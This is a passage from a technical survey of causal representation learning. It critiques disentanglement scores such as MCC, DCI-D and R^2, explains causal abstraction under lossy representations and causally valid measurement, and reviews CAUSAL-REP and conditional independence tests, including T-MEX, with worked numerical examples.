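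DCI-disentanglement, or DCI-D, measures whether each coordinate is useful for predicting only one variable. It starts from a predictor for every true variable and records how important each coordinate is to it. For coordinate $i$, let $p_{j|i}$ be the share of its total importance that goes to variable $j$. The coordinate's score is

$$D_i = 1 - \frac{-\sum_j p_{j|i} \log p_{j|i}}{\log n},$$

which is 1 if all the importance goes to one variable and 0 if it is spread evenly. DCI-D averages these values, giving more weight to more important coordinates. It targets separate variables, but several coordinates may share one variable.

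### One encoder, three verdicts

Take two variables with variance 1 and an encoder that mixes them:

$$\hat Z_1 = Z_1 + 0.5 Z_2, \qquad \hat Z_2 = 0.5 Z_1 + Z_2.$$

This is affine recovery with substantial mixing. A linear predictor can undo the mixing exactly, with $Z_1 = 1.33 \hat Z_1 - 0.67 \hat Z_2$, so $R^2$ is 1. If we measure importance by the size of these coefficients, each coordinate is twice as important for one variable as for the other, and DCI-D is only 0.08.

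If $\rho$ is the correlation between $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, the MCC is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1 + 0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25 + \rho}}.$$

| Correlation of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC of the mixed encoder | 0.866 | 0.894 | 0.945 | 0.978 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

As the correlation goes from 0 to 0.9, the MCC rises from 0.894 to 0.989 although the encoder stays the same, because any blend of two nearly equal variables is nearly equal to both. Rain and river level in the town correlate at 0.8, so an encoder with this much mixing would score 0.978. An encoder that dropped the river level and output the rain twice would still score $(1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9$. Causal representation learning is meant for variables that affect one another. Such variables tend to be correlated, which makes a high MCC weaker evidence that the encoder has separated them.

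Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The third pillar of causal analysis?*, go further and state that the MCC is 1 for mixed coordinates such as $aZ_2 + bZ_3$. This is not true in general. The squared correlation between $Z_2$ and the mixture is

$$1 - \frac{b^2 (1 - \rho^2)}{a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between $Z_2$ and $Z_3$. It reaches 1 only in the limit where the two variables become perfectly correlated or the unwanted share $b$ disappears. Yao and colleagues do report an MCC of 1.0000 in a simulation where one of three coordinates was a mixture. For the score to round to that value, the matching variable must have explained at least 99.97% of the mixture's variance. The simulation is thus close to the limiting case. The underlying complaint, that the MCC can be very high despite mixing, is correct.

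They make a similar complaint about $R^2$. Suppose $Z_2 = aZ_1 + e$, where the noise $e$ is independent of $Z_1$, and a coordinate $\hat Z_1$ depends on $Z_1$ alone. One might hope for a score of zero when using this coordinate to predict $Z_2$. But

$$R^2(Z_2, \hat Z_1) = \frac{a^2 \operatorname{Var}(Z_1)}{a^2 \operatorname{Var}(Z_1) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}\; R^2(Z_1, \hat Z_1).$$

For rain and river level, with $a = 0.8$ and a noise variance of 0.36, a coordinate that recovers rain perfectly gets an $R^2$ of 0.64 for the river level. This score measures how well rain predicts the river level, not whether the encoder mixed the two.

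In one of their simulations, this would lead to the wrong choice of encoder. A well-trained encoder isolated $Z_1$, and its coordinate had $R^2$ values of 0.75 and 0.80 for two other variables that depend on $Z_1$. Yao and colleagues then added those two variables to the coordinate, one with a positive weight and the other with a negative one. The $R^2$ values fell to 0.54 and 0.66, so the contaminated coordinate appeared to isolate $Z_1$ better than the original.

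### Four properties that a score should have

*Who Guards the Guardians?* turns such examples into a systematic test. Joshi and colleagues computed the coordinates directly from the true variables with known formulas instead of training encoders, so any misleading result had to come from the score itself. They propose four properties.

**A score should not depend on the correlation between the true variables.** The MCC does, and it reached up to 0.97 for encoders that mix the variables. DCI-D fell close to zero with even moderate mixing, so it is hard to use it to tell an encoder that mixes the variables but keeps all the information from one that has lost the information. $R^2$ does not depend on the correlation, since a linear predictor can undo the mixing at any correlation short of 1.

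**A score should penalise an encoder for losing information, but not for omitting redundant variables.** Joshi and colleagues use the example of an electric circuit, where temperature determines the resistance, and resistance and current together determine the voltage. An encoder that outputs only temperature and current loses no information, because the resistance and voltage can be worked out from them. If it also dropped the current, it would lose information.

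The MCC doesn't distinguish these cases because it averages only over the variables it has matched. It remained at 1 when the encoder kept only one of ten independent variables. $R^2$ correctly fell in proportion to the number of missing variables. It also detected when a missing variable was the cube of one that remained, but not when the missing variable depended on two others jointly, as voltage does. Joshi and colleagues prove that missing variables don't affect DCI-D given unlimited data, yet in their simulations with 1,000 samples it fell as variables went missing. A predictor fitted to limited data may assign some importance to coordinates even when there is nothing to predict.

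**A score should stay the same when extra coordinates don't change what the encoder has recovered.** An encoder might represent an angle by its sine and cosine, which together determine it, but the MCC can use only one of the two. As Joshi and colleagues increased the number of coordinates per variable from 2 to 10, the MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, although the variables remained fully recoverable. DCI-D had the opposite problem with linear mixtures, rising from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew. $R^2$ fell sharply on some nonlinear codes when it was computed with an unsuitable predictor. All the scores were stable only when the extra coordinates were rescaled copies.

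**An encoder that outputs pure noise should score about zero.** $R^2$ does, provided that it is computed on fresh data. The MCC picks the best match among many coordinates, and in a small sample some will correlate with the true variable by luck. With $m$ coordinates and $N$ samples, the largest of these chance correlations is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \log m}{N}}.$$

Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for noise with 10 coordinates and 20 samples, where their formula gives 0.48. They attribute the gap to small-sample effects, but these can't explain it, because with 20 samples the largest of ten chance correlations averages only a little over 0.4, and the expected MCC can't be higher than that. The reported value would make sense if they computed the correlations on a held-out fifth of the data, as they did for the other scores, because that leaves four samples, and noise scores roughly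 0.8 with four samples.

Noise that scores 0.4 is still a problem. But the formula doesn't support their rule of thumb that the MCC becomes unreliable once the number of coordinates exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. The score for noise depends much more on the number of samples than on the number of coordinates. Ten coordinates and ten samples give 0.68, while 4,096 coordinates and 500 samples give 0.18, even though the ratio of coordinates to samples is eight times as high. A safer approach, which they also recommend, is to report the score of a random encoder of the same size on the same number of samples as a baseline.

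Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$ for correlated variables. It is suitable for testing affine or block recovery, but it cannot reliably show whether each coordinate represents a single variable, since the mixed encoder above has a perfect $R^2$. In a linear setting, a simple remedy is to predict each learned coordinate from all the true variables together, instead of predicting the true variables from the learned coordinates. For $\hat Z_1$, the coefficients are 1 and 0.5 whatever the correlation, which shows the mixing clearly. Yao and colleagues' T-MEX score applies the same idea to nonlinear relationships by testing whether a coordinate still depends on a variable once the others are known.

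## Preserving the information needed to predict causal effects

A representation can be useful without recovering every causal variable. To predict how a dam would affect bridge closures, we need the river level but not the colour of anyone's coat. The effect we want to predict determines which details a representation can discard or distort while still giving the right answer about an intervention.

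### Merging values that have different effects

Blood carries cholesterol in two main forms, LDL and HDL. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of LDL raises a person's heart-risk score by 2 and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1:

$$\text{score} := 2\,\text{LDL} - \text{HDL} + U.$$

A representation keeps only the total, LDL + HDL, and someone asks what would happen to the score if the total rose by 1.

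| How the total rises by 1 | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| LDL rises by 1 | +2 |
| HDL rises by 1 | −1 |
| Each rises by 0.5 | +0.5 |
| LDL rises by 2, HDL falls by 1 | +5 |

If a share $s$ of the increase comes from LDL, the score changes by $2s - (1 - s) = 3s - 1$. "Raise the total by 1" therefore has no single effect. More data on totals and scores wouldn't determine the effect, because the instruction doesn't specify $s$.

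Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, use cholesterol to illustrate a violation of the "abstract invariance condition". Under this condition, a representation may merge two values only if they have the same downstream effects. Let $\tau$ be the function that turns detailed values into the representation, and let $f$ be the equation for a downstream variable. If two settings $v_1$ and $v_2$ look the same in the representation, so that $\tau(v_1) = \tau(v_2)$, the condition requires

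$$\tau\big(f(pa_1, u)\big) = \tau\big(f(pa_2, u)\big) \quad \text{for every value } u \text{ of the noise},$$

where $pa_1$ and $pa_2$ are the values of the variable's direct causes in the two settings. Since $\tau$ also applies to the outputs, differences that the representation ignores anyway don't count.

The total fails this test, but 2 LDL − HDL passes it, as long as cholesterol affects nothing else in the model. If we add a variable that depends on LDL alone, 2 LDL − HDL fails too. A representation can therefore be adequate for one set of downstream variables but inadequate for a larger set.

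The condition is strict because it must hold for every value of the noise. In the trial described earlier, half the patients recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated. Merging "treated" with "untreated" would leave the recovery rate at 50%, but it would violate the condition because the treatment changes which patients recover.

### How much can go when the equations are unknown

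When we know the equations, we can sometimes discard much of the information in the variables and still predict their effects. *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference* (Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of an election in which three districts each vote for candidate A or B. The districts can vote in eight different combinations, but the outcome depends only on how many of them A wins, so four values are enough. Since a majority decides the election, these can be reduced further to two values, "two or three" and "none or one".

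Usually we don't know the equations. For this case, Kroeger and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that, without further information, only representations that merge nothing are guaranteed to satisfy the condition. For example, we can safely merge a photograph of an animal with the same photograph turned by 90 degrees if the downstream label is "cat" or "dog", but not if the label indicates whether the animal is lying on its side. We can't determine from the photographs alone which label somebody will care about.

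They solve this by assuming some invariances in advance. They call a transformation a structural invariance if applying it to a variable never changes the output of any equation that uses the variable. If we know several such transformations, we can merge all values connected by a chain of them, and the condition still holds. Standard training methods can then learn the merged representation, for example by giving similar vectors to a picture and its rotated copy.

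The same point applies to the image classifiers of Lv and colleagues, which learned to ignore changes in style. Ignoring style is safe when the downstream task depends only on an animal's species, but a representation trained this way could not be used to estimate how an artist's style affects the price of a painting.

### Giving a lossy intervention a definite meaning

Xia and Bareinboim instead allow violations. They interpret an intervention on the representation as a random choice among the detailed interventions that match it. The probabilities are those with which the detailed values normally occur, given the variable's causes.

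In their example, two equally common insurance companies sell three plans, and the plan determines how likely the insurer is to approve a claim.

| Plan | Price | Share at company 1 | Share at company 2 | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheap | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | Cheap | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | Expensive | 50% | 50% | 90% |

An analyst records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive. The two cheap plans have very different effects, so "give everyone a cheap plan" is ambiguous. Under Xia and Bareinboim's interpretation, customers of company 1 get plan 1 with probability 0.8 and plan 2 with probability 0.2, because those are the proportions among its cheap plans. The approval rates are then

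$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

for companies 1 and 2, and the overall rate is 0.50. (Xia and Bareinboim print 0.596, because they weight the companies 70 to 30 in this step, contrary to their own model.)

The lost detail also changes the causal graph. In the full model, the company affects approval only through the plan, so once we know the plan, knowing the company doesn't help us predict approval. But if we know only that the plan is cheap, the company still matters a great deal, so the simplified graph needs an extra arrow from company to approval. The river gauge that reads only "high" or "low" broke an expected independence in the same way. If a merged variable has two effects, the lost detail can influence both, so the graph needs a hidden common cause between them. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a set of such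 rules produces a graph with exactly the right constraints. We can then use ordinary causal inference methods on the simplified variables.

The drawback is that the answers depend on the population. Suppose that LDL and HDL vary independently, follow bell curves and have no causes within the model. If LDL has four times the variance of HDL, then people whose totals differ by 1 differ on average by 0.8 in LDL and 0.2 in HDL. Raising the total by 1 then raises the risk score by $3 \times 0.8 - 1 = 1.4$. If HDL has four times the variance of LDL, raising the total by 1 lowers the score by 0.4. Each answer is correct for its population, but neither predicts the effect of a drug that raises only HDL. In both populations, that drug lowers the score by 1 for each unit it adds to HDL. Kroeger and colleagues similarly object that this approach needs additional assumptions about the random choice and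 that fewer effects can be determined from the data.

Xia and Bareinboim ran two experiments on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. In one, the digit influenced the picture, which determined a colour label. The representation reduced each picture to "light" or "dark". They trained neural networks, structured like causal models, to estimate how setting the shade would affect the colour label for a given digit. When the causal graph included an extra arrow from digit to label, the error shrank as the amount of data grew, but without that arrow the network could not learn the right answer from any amount of data. A network that used the full pictures also improved with more data but had larger errors, because it had to model many more dimensions.

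The other experiment tested whether a model could generate the right pictures after an intervention. In the training data, zeros were red and fives were cyan. Pictures observed to show a zero should therefore be red, but forcing the digit to be zero should give zeros of every colour. A picture that originally showed a five should become a cyan zero. An earlier method produced all three results with a representation of 16 numbers but failed with a single bit. The new method succeeded even with one bit, because it draws the missing details at random from the appropriate distribution. The evidence, which consists of sample pictures, shows that a causal model can work with a tiny representation, but the sampling step has to supply most of the pictures' content.

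### Replacing a variable with a distorted copy

A representation can also keep all the information about a variable but change its scale. Identifiability theorems often allow this, since they guarantee recovery of each variable only up to an invertible function. Whether the change matters depends on how we want to use the variable.

Yao and colleagues call a learned measurement "causally valid" for a given formula if it can replace the true variable in the formula without changing the result:

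$$g(\hat Z) = g(Z).$$

Here $g$ is a formula that computes a causal effect, such as an average treatment effect, from data. A measurement can be valid for one formula but not for another.

Even a change of units can change the estimated average effect of a cause on an outcome. Suppose rain raises the river level with a coefficient of 0.8. If an encoder doubles the rain values and triples the river-level values, the estimated coefficient becomes $0.8 \times 3/2 = 1.2$. In general, scaling the cause by $\alpha_1$ and the effect by $\alpha_2$ changes a coefficient $a$ to $(\alpha_2/\alpha_1)\,a$.

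A nonlinear distortion can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose the river rises by 4 metres in every storm. After the town installs new drains, it rises by 1 metre in half of the storms and by 8 metres in the other half. The drains increase the average rise from 4 to 4.5 metres. If the encoder outputs the base-2 logarithm of the rise, the average output falls from 2 to $(0 + 3)/2 = 1.5$, and the drains appear to help. This encoder would score perfectly on any test based on rank correlation. To estimate the effect in metres, we need measurements in metres, or at least enough labelled examples to convert the coordinate back to metres.

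Confounders are more forgiving. Let $V$ be the severity of a disease, which influences both the treatment $T$ and the outcome $Y$. If severity is the only confounder, we can compute the effect by comparing patients of equal severity and averaging over the severities:

$$E[Y \mid do(T = t)] = E_V\big[\,E[Y \mid V, T = t]\,\big].$$

An invertible function of $V$ gives each severity a new label but sorts the patients into the same groups. The size of each group and the average within it stay the same, so the result does too.

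This works only if the adjustment is flexible enough. Suppose $V$ follows a standard bell curve, the dose is $T := V + N$ with noise $N$ of variance 1, and the outcome is $Y := V + U_Y$, so the treatment does nothing. A regression of $Y$ on $T$ alone gives a coefficient of 0.5. Adding $V$ to the regression correctly reduces it to 0. But if the encoder provides $V^3$ and we add that instead, the coefficient is 0.29. A straight line in $V^3$ explains only 60% of the variance of $V$, and the remaining 40% still confounds the comparison:

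$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 1} \approx 0.29.$$

A regression that can fit curves would fit the cube root and give the correct answer. Yao and colleagues say that such distortions do not affect adjustment by linear regression, but their proof covers only the full conditional average, and this example shows that the claim does not extend to a linear fit.

Several confounders can also stay mixed together. If we need to adjust for rain $R$ and river level $L$, adjusting for both $R + L$ and $R - L$ works just as well. But the block must contain the right variables, because conditioning on a common effect of treatment and outcome would create a new bias.

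Instruments tolerate distortion for a different reason. An instrument is a variable that changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment and is independent of the hidden confounders. The size of a randomly assigned discount on a drug might be one. If each unit of the drug changes the outcome by a constant $\beta$, then with $I$ for the instrument,

$$\beta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y, I)}{\operatorname{Cov}(T, I)}.$$

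Any function of the discount is also independent of the confounders, so both covariances change by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. The distorted instrument must still covary with the treatment, or the ratio becomes 0/0.

| Role of the learned variable | Does an invertible distortion change the estimated effect? |
|---|---|
| Treatment or outcome | Yes, in size and possibly in sign |
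| Confounder, flexible adjustment | No |
| Confounder, linear adjustment | It can |
| Instrument, constant effect per unit | No, if it still covaries with the treatment |

An invertible representation of a confounder is sufficient to adjust for it, but not necessary. If LDL and HDL confound the effect of a drug on the risk score, adjusting for the single number 2 LDL − HDL gives the correct answer, because LDL and HDL influence the score only through that number. This is true even if doctors prescribe the drug based on LDL alone. The number then violates the abstract invariance condition, which covers every equation in the model, but causal validity requires only that this one estimate be correct.

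### Necessary and sufficient features

A representation may keep too much information as well as too little. For example, a network that recognises dogs may rely on the grass in the background, which often appears with dogs but doesn't make a picture one of a dog. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2024) uses counterfactuals to define two conditions that grass fails.

Let $Y(Z = z)$ be the label that a picture would have if we changed it so that its representation $Z$ had the value $z$. A representation is "non-spurious" if adding the feature to a picture without it would produce the label. Wang and Jordan measure this by the probability of sufficiency:

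$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y(Z = z) = y \mid Z \neq z,\; Y \neq y\big).$$

Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog changes the label to "dog", but adding grass doesn't.

A representation is "efficient" if removing the feature would remove the label, which the probability of necessity measures:

$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y(Z \neq z) \neq y \mid Z = z,\; Y = y\big).$$

The feature "has a dog's face and four visible legs" does badly here because hiding one leg removes the feature even though the picture still shows a dog.

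The probability of necessity and sufficiency combines the two. It is the probability that the label would be present with the feature and absent without it:

$$\text{PNS} = P\big(Y(Z = z) = y,\; Y(Z \neq z) \neq y\big).$$

Wang and Jordan also define a conditional version for representations with several coordinates. It changes one coordinate while holding the others fixed, so a coordinate that duplicates another scores low.

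### From counterfactuals to data

These probabilities are counterfactual, and experiments alone usually can't determine them. But experiments do give a lower bound:

$$\text{PNS} \;\geq\; P\big(Y = y \mid do(Z = z)\big) - P\big(Y = y \mid do(Z \neq z)\big).$$

Suppose annotators label a picture "dog" if it shows a dog's face and "not dog" otherwise, but make a random mistake in 20% of cases. The label is "dog" with probability 0.8 if we add a face and 0.2 if we remove it, so the lower bound on the PNS is 0.6. The true PNS is 0.8, because the label follows the face whenever the annotator makes no mistake. The bound is lower because it subtracts the other 20% of cases, in which adding a face changes the label from "dog" to "not dog". If there were no such cases, the bound would be exact.

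The next step is to estimate the effects of interventions from ordinary labelled pictures. There are many ways to add a dog's face to a picture. Wang and Jordan average over them, weighting each by how often such pictures occur given the picture's general design, $D$. This is much like Xia and Bareinboim's random choice among detailed interventions, and it makes the result depend on the population in the same way. Wang and Jordan point out that if most of the dogs shown without a face in a dataset are looking away, annotators will still label them as dogs, and a dog's face will not count as necessary.

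They assume that the design influences the pixels, the pixels determine the label, and no hidden variable influences both pixels and label. These assumptions are reasonable when annotators assign labels by looking at the pictures. They would fail for the street camera if the labels came from the bridge's logbook, because editing a picture would not change what the logbook recorded. Every feature of the picture, including the river level, would then have a probability of sufficiency of zero. If annotators instead guessed from the pictures whether the bridge was closed, umbrellas in the pictures might be a real cause of their guesses. A "non-spurious" feature is therefore one that causes the label, but it may not cause the event that the label describes.

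Even without confounding, estimation is difficult because pixels are redundant. If two pixels always have the same value, no dataset can show which one the label depends on. Wang and Jordan handle this with three assumptions:

- The picture determines its design $D$, at least up to an invertible function.
- Given the design, the pixels that the representation uses can still take all their usual values.
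- Those pixels can occur in every combination of values.

The effect of a feature is then an average over designs:

$$P\big(Y \mid do(Z = z)\big) = \int P(Y \mid Z = z, D)\, P(D)\, dD.$$

The first two assumptions are in tension because it must be possible to infer the design from the whole picture, but not to infer from the design the pixels that the representation uses. Representations that depend on a few scattered pixels are more likely to satisfy both assumptions.

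### CAUSAL-REP and its results

Wang and Jordan turn the lower bound into a training method called CAUSAL-REP. It first fits a statistical model that summarises each picture or text by a few hidden numbers, which serve as the design. It then searches for a representation $f$ with coordinates $f_1, \ldots, f_d$ that maximises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \log \underline{\text{PNS}}\,(f_j, Y \mid \text{other coordinates}) + \lambda R(f),$$

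where the underline denotes the lower bound. The term $R(f)$ penalises coordinates that the design predicts almost perfectly, as well as large weights, because both suggest that the assumptions fail. Finally, a new classifier learns to predict the label from the representation alone.

The conditional version of the score is essential. Suppose 40% of pictures show a dog's face, and grass and the face are either both present or both absent in 90% of pictures. With the annotators from before, pictures with grass have the label "dog" 71% of the time and those without grass 24% of the time. Without adjustment, grass appears to have a PNS of at least 0.47. Comparing pictures with and without grass separately among those that show a face and those that don't reduces this to 0. An earlier version of the paper, Wang and Jordan's *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2022), reports simulations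 with this structure. The conditional score identified the spurious feature, while that feature's unconditional score rose as the feature became more correlated with the real cause.

The same version tests CAUSAL-REP on reviews, with logistic regression as the comparison. In one experiment, Wang and Jordan randomly added the words "as", "also", "am" and "an" to positive reviews. Logistic regression ranked these among its most informative words, and its accuracy fell on test reviews without them. CAUSAL-REP picked more relevant words, and its accuracy was stable. Another experiment used existing review datasets that have both an ordinary test set and an altered, "counterfactual" one:

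| Dataset | Logistic regression, ordinary | CAUSAL-REP, ordinary | Logistic regression, altered | CAUSAL-REP, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-L | 66.9% | 64.5% | 59.1% | 64.2% |
| IMDB-S | 83.6% | 68.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% |
| Kindle | 85.0% | 61.8% | 46.8% | 57.2% |

CAUSAL-REP did 5 to 10 percentage points better on all the altered sets but as much as 23 points worse on the ordinary sets. It avoids misleading words partly by discarding a lot of predictive information, and its accuracy on the altered Kindle reviews was still only 57.2%.

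The results on celebrity photographs are also mixed. Wang and Jordan chose training pictures in which a target attribute, such as arched eyebrows, was strongly correlated with another attribute, such as bags under the eyes. They tested on pictures in which this correlation was reversed or nearly absent. CAUSAL-REP beat a directly trained network in all seven pairs of attributes, but in five its accuracy was only 52 to 59%. A simpler method, which uses the hidden numbers of the statistical model directly as the representation, beat CAUSAL-REP in three of the seven pairs. For moustaches, with sex as the misleading attribute, the simpler method reached 85.5% and CAUSAL-REP 78.7%. Only men had moustaches in these pictures, which violates the second assumption.

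Wang and Jordan acknowledge two limits that follow from the method itself. If dogs and grass always appeared together in training, the hidden design would determine both, and CAUSAL-REP would use neither. For similar reasons, it can miss a real cause of the label that also makes many pixels vary together, such as a texture. Wang and Jordan also say that a high score may not improve predictions on new kinds of data, because the score depends on the population.

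*Representation Learning* (Wang, 2025) restates the programme in one page without formulas. It keeps sufficiency and necessity as the conditions for labelled data. For unlabelled data, the condition is that the coordinates' features don't causally affect each other, though they may be correlated. That would rule out having one coordinate for rain and another for river level. Wang also claims that capturing sufficient causes "ensures" that a representation generalises well to new datasets, which is a stronger claim than the 2024 paper supports.

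### Why predictive information is not enough

These conditions preserve different things, and none of them is the same as preserving everything that helps to predict an outcome.

| Condition | What the representation must keep | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract invariance | Every difference that changes a downstream variable | Differences without downstream effects |
| Xia and Bareinboim's lossy version | No particular detail, but the graph must include the extra dependences | Any detail, if an average over the population is an acceptable answer |
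| Causally valid measurement | Whatever one formula needs | The scale of a confounder, but not of an outcome |
| High probability of sufficiency | Features that would produce the label | Other features that would also produce it |
| High probability of necessity | Features without which the label would disappear | Redundant features |
| All predictive information | Everything that improves prediction | Anything that doesn't, including some confounders |

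Losing a confounder in this way can bias an estimate. In another invented example, a disease has equally many severe and mild cases. Doctors give a drug mostly to severe cases, and the drug raises every patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points.

| Cases | Share treated | Recovery if untreated | Recovery if treated | Recovery overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 10% | 60% | 50% |
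| Mild | 20% | 40% | 90% | 50% |

Half of the severe cases and half of the mild cases recover, so severity alone does not predict recovery. A representation of patients' pre-treatment histories can therefore discard severity without losing any information about recovery. But without severity, we can only compare the 66% of treated patients who recover with the 34% of untreated patients who do, which gives an effect of 32 percentage points instead of 50. Merging the two groups would violate the abstract invariance condition, since a severe and a mild case with the same treatment have different chances of recovery. The exactly equal recovery rates are contrived, but a network that compresses its input may also drop a variable that is only slightly predictive.

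Keeping every detail of the data doesn't guarantee a correct estimate either. In Bareinboim and colleagues' hypothetical population, treated patients survived more often even though the drug lowered survival. If the records list only treatment and survival, the drug's effect estimated from an exact copy of them still has the wrong sign, because the confounder is missing.

Preserving all predictive information can also require spurious features. If the street camera measured the river level perfectly, the umbrellas would add nothing to a prediction of bridge closures. But suppose the camera's reading has an error with half the variance of the level itself, and the number of umbrellas correlates with the level at 0.6. With everything in standard units, the best linear estimate of the river level is

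$$0.56 \times \text{reading} + 0.26 \times \text{umbrellas}.$$

Including the number of umbrellas in the representation makes predictions of the river's level more accurate in ordinary weather, but too high on a sunny morning when the council hands out free umbrellas.

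## Conditional independence tests on learned representations

Rain causes both high rivers and umbrellas, so a coordinate that measures the river level perfectly correlates with the number of umbrellas, as does one that estimates the river level partly from umbrellas. The difference appears only among days with the same rain and the same river level, when the perfect coordinate is constant but the other still rises with the number of umbrellas. Conditional independence tests check for this remaining dependence.

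### Dependence that correlation misses

Independence tests can also find relationships that leave the correlation at zero. Suppose $X$ takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and $Y = X^2$. The average of $X$ is 0, so the covariance is the average of $XY$:

$$\frac{(-2)(4) + (-1)(1) + 0 + (1)(1) + (2)(4)}{5} = 0.$$

The same happens for any $X$ whose distribution is symmetric about 0, because every positive product has a matching negative one. Yet $Y$ depends completely on $X$. It always equals 4 when $X$ is 2 and never when $X$ is 1, whereas if the two were independent, it would equal 4 in 40% of cases whatever the value of $X$.

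A learned coordinate could have this relationship to the river if, for example, it measured how unusual the river level is, whether high or low. Joshi and colleagues mention a noisy version, $X^2$ plus random error, but the noisy relationships in their comparison of scores are all linear.

Two variables are independent exactly when no function of one correlates with any function of the other. Here it is enough to square $X$. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, cite a similar rule for the conditional case. $A$ and $B$ are independent given $S$ exactly when

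$$E[f(A, S)\, g(B, S)] = 0$$

for all functions $f$ and $g$ that average to zero at every value of $S$. No test can try every function on a finite sample, so each one searches for some kinds of dependence and misses others.

### How the tests work

A test starts from a null hypothesis, here that $A$ and $B$ are independent given $S$. It uses the data to compute a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. At a significance level of 5%, we reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. A valid test at this level rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis.

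The simplest test uses the partial correlation $r$. With $n$ observations and $k$ conditioning variables, Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, give the statistic as

$$\sqrt{n - k - 3}\;\operatorname{artanh}(|r|),$$

and we reject at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96. For 100 days, one conditioning variable and a partial correlation of 0.2, it is 1.99, just enough to reject. With 20 conditioning variables it is 1.78, which is not enough. This test detects only straight-line dependence.

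Shah and Peters's own test, the generalised covariance measure, lets us use any regression method. We predict $A$ from $S$ and $B$ from $S$, and for each observation $i$ multiply the two prediction errors to get $R_i$. The statistic is

$$T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\;\overline{R}}{\text{standard deviation of } R_i}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, the test statistic follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, provided the two regressions estimate the conditional means accurately enough. The product of their mean squared errors must shrink faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. With 10,000 observations, for instance, a mean squared error well below 0.01 for each estimated conditional mean would be enough.

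Poor regressions produce false positives. For example, let $S$ follow a standard normal distribution, and let $A$ and $B$ each equal $S^2$ plus independent noise of variance 1. $A$ and $B$ are independent given $S$, but $S^2$ is uncorrelated with $S$, so linear regressions of $A$ and $B$ on $S$ leave residuals with a correlation of 2/3.

The ordinary partial correlation test can reject too often when the amount of noise varies, even if the regressions are correct. Shah and Peters give the example $A = S \cdot N_A$ and $B = S \cdot N_B$, where $S$, $N_A$ and $N_B$ are independent standard normal variables. $A$ and $B$ are independent given $S$, but $S$ determines how widely both vary. The product $AB$ has three times the variance that the test assumes, so a test at the 5% level rejects about 26% of the time in large samples. The denominator of $T$ corrects for this.

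The generalised covariance measure still fails to detect the dependence in $Y = X^2$, since the prediction errors are uncorrelated. A later method, the projected covariance measure, tests whether the average of $B$ at a given $S$ depends on $A$. It can detect that the average of $X^2$ depends on $X$. If the roles are swapped, it detects no dependence, because the average of $X$ is 0 whatever the value of $X^2$.

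Kernel tests can detect a wider range of relationships. A kernel is a formula for how similar two observations are. *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (Zhang, 2012) introduced a widely used version, the KCI test. The test uses regression to remove what $S$ explains, then builds one table of similarities between all pairs of observations for $A$ and another for $B$. It multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is large when observations that are alike in $A$ also tend to be alike in $B$. For example, days with nearly equal $X$ also have nearly equal $X^2$. Computing time grows with the cube of the sample size, so doubling the data makes the test take about eight times as long.

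Kernel tests also depend on the accuracy of their regressions. In *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024) trace excess false positives to regression bias, which they reduce by splitting the data, using auxiliary data or, where possible, fitting simpler functions. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) shows that if the number of test points grows while the regression errors stay the same, the statistic will almost surely exceed the threshold, even when the null hypothesis is true.

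### T-MEX

Yao and colleagues use such tests to score representations. Their score, T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity), counts how often the test results differ from the pattern we would expect if each coordinate measured only what it should. It takes three steps:

1. For each learned coordinate $\hat Z_j$ and true variable $Z_i$, write $V_{ij} = 1$ if the coordinate should measure the variable and 0 if it should not. The expectation can come from an identifiability theorem or from the needs of a particular causal estimate.
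2. Test the null hypothesis that $\hat Z_j$ is independent of $Z_i$ given all the other true variables. Write $W_{ij} = 1$ if the test rejects it and 0 otherwise.
3. Count the entries where $V$ and $W$ differ. A score of 0 means that the results match the expected pattern completely.

Suppose three coordinates should measure rain, river level and umbrellas, but the third is umbrellas plus half the river level. With perfect tests the score is 1, because the third coordinate unexpectedly depends on the river level. The rain coordinate causes no mismatch because it is independent of the river level once we know the rain, even though it predicts the river level with an $R^2$ of 0.64.

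Real tests make mistakes. Let $N$ be the number of true variables, $M$ the number of coordinates and $|V|$ the number of ones in $V$. If each test is valid at level $\alpha$ and has a power of at least $\beta$, then a representation that fits the expected pattern has an average score of at most

$$\alpha\,(MN - |V|) + (1 - \beta)\,|V|.$$

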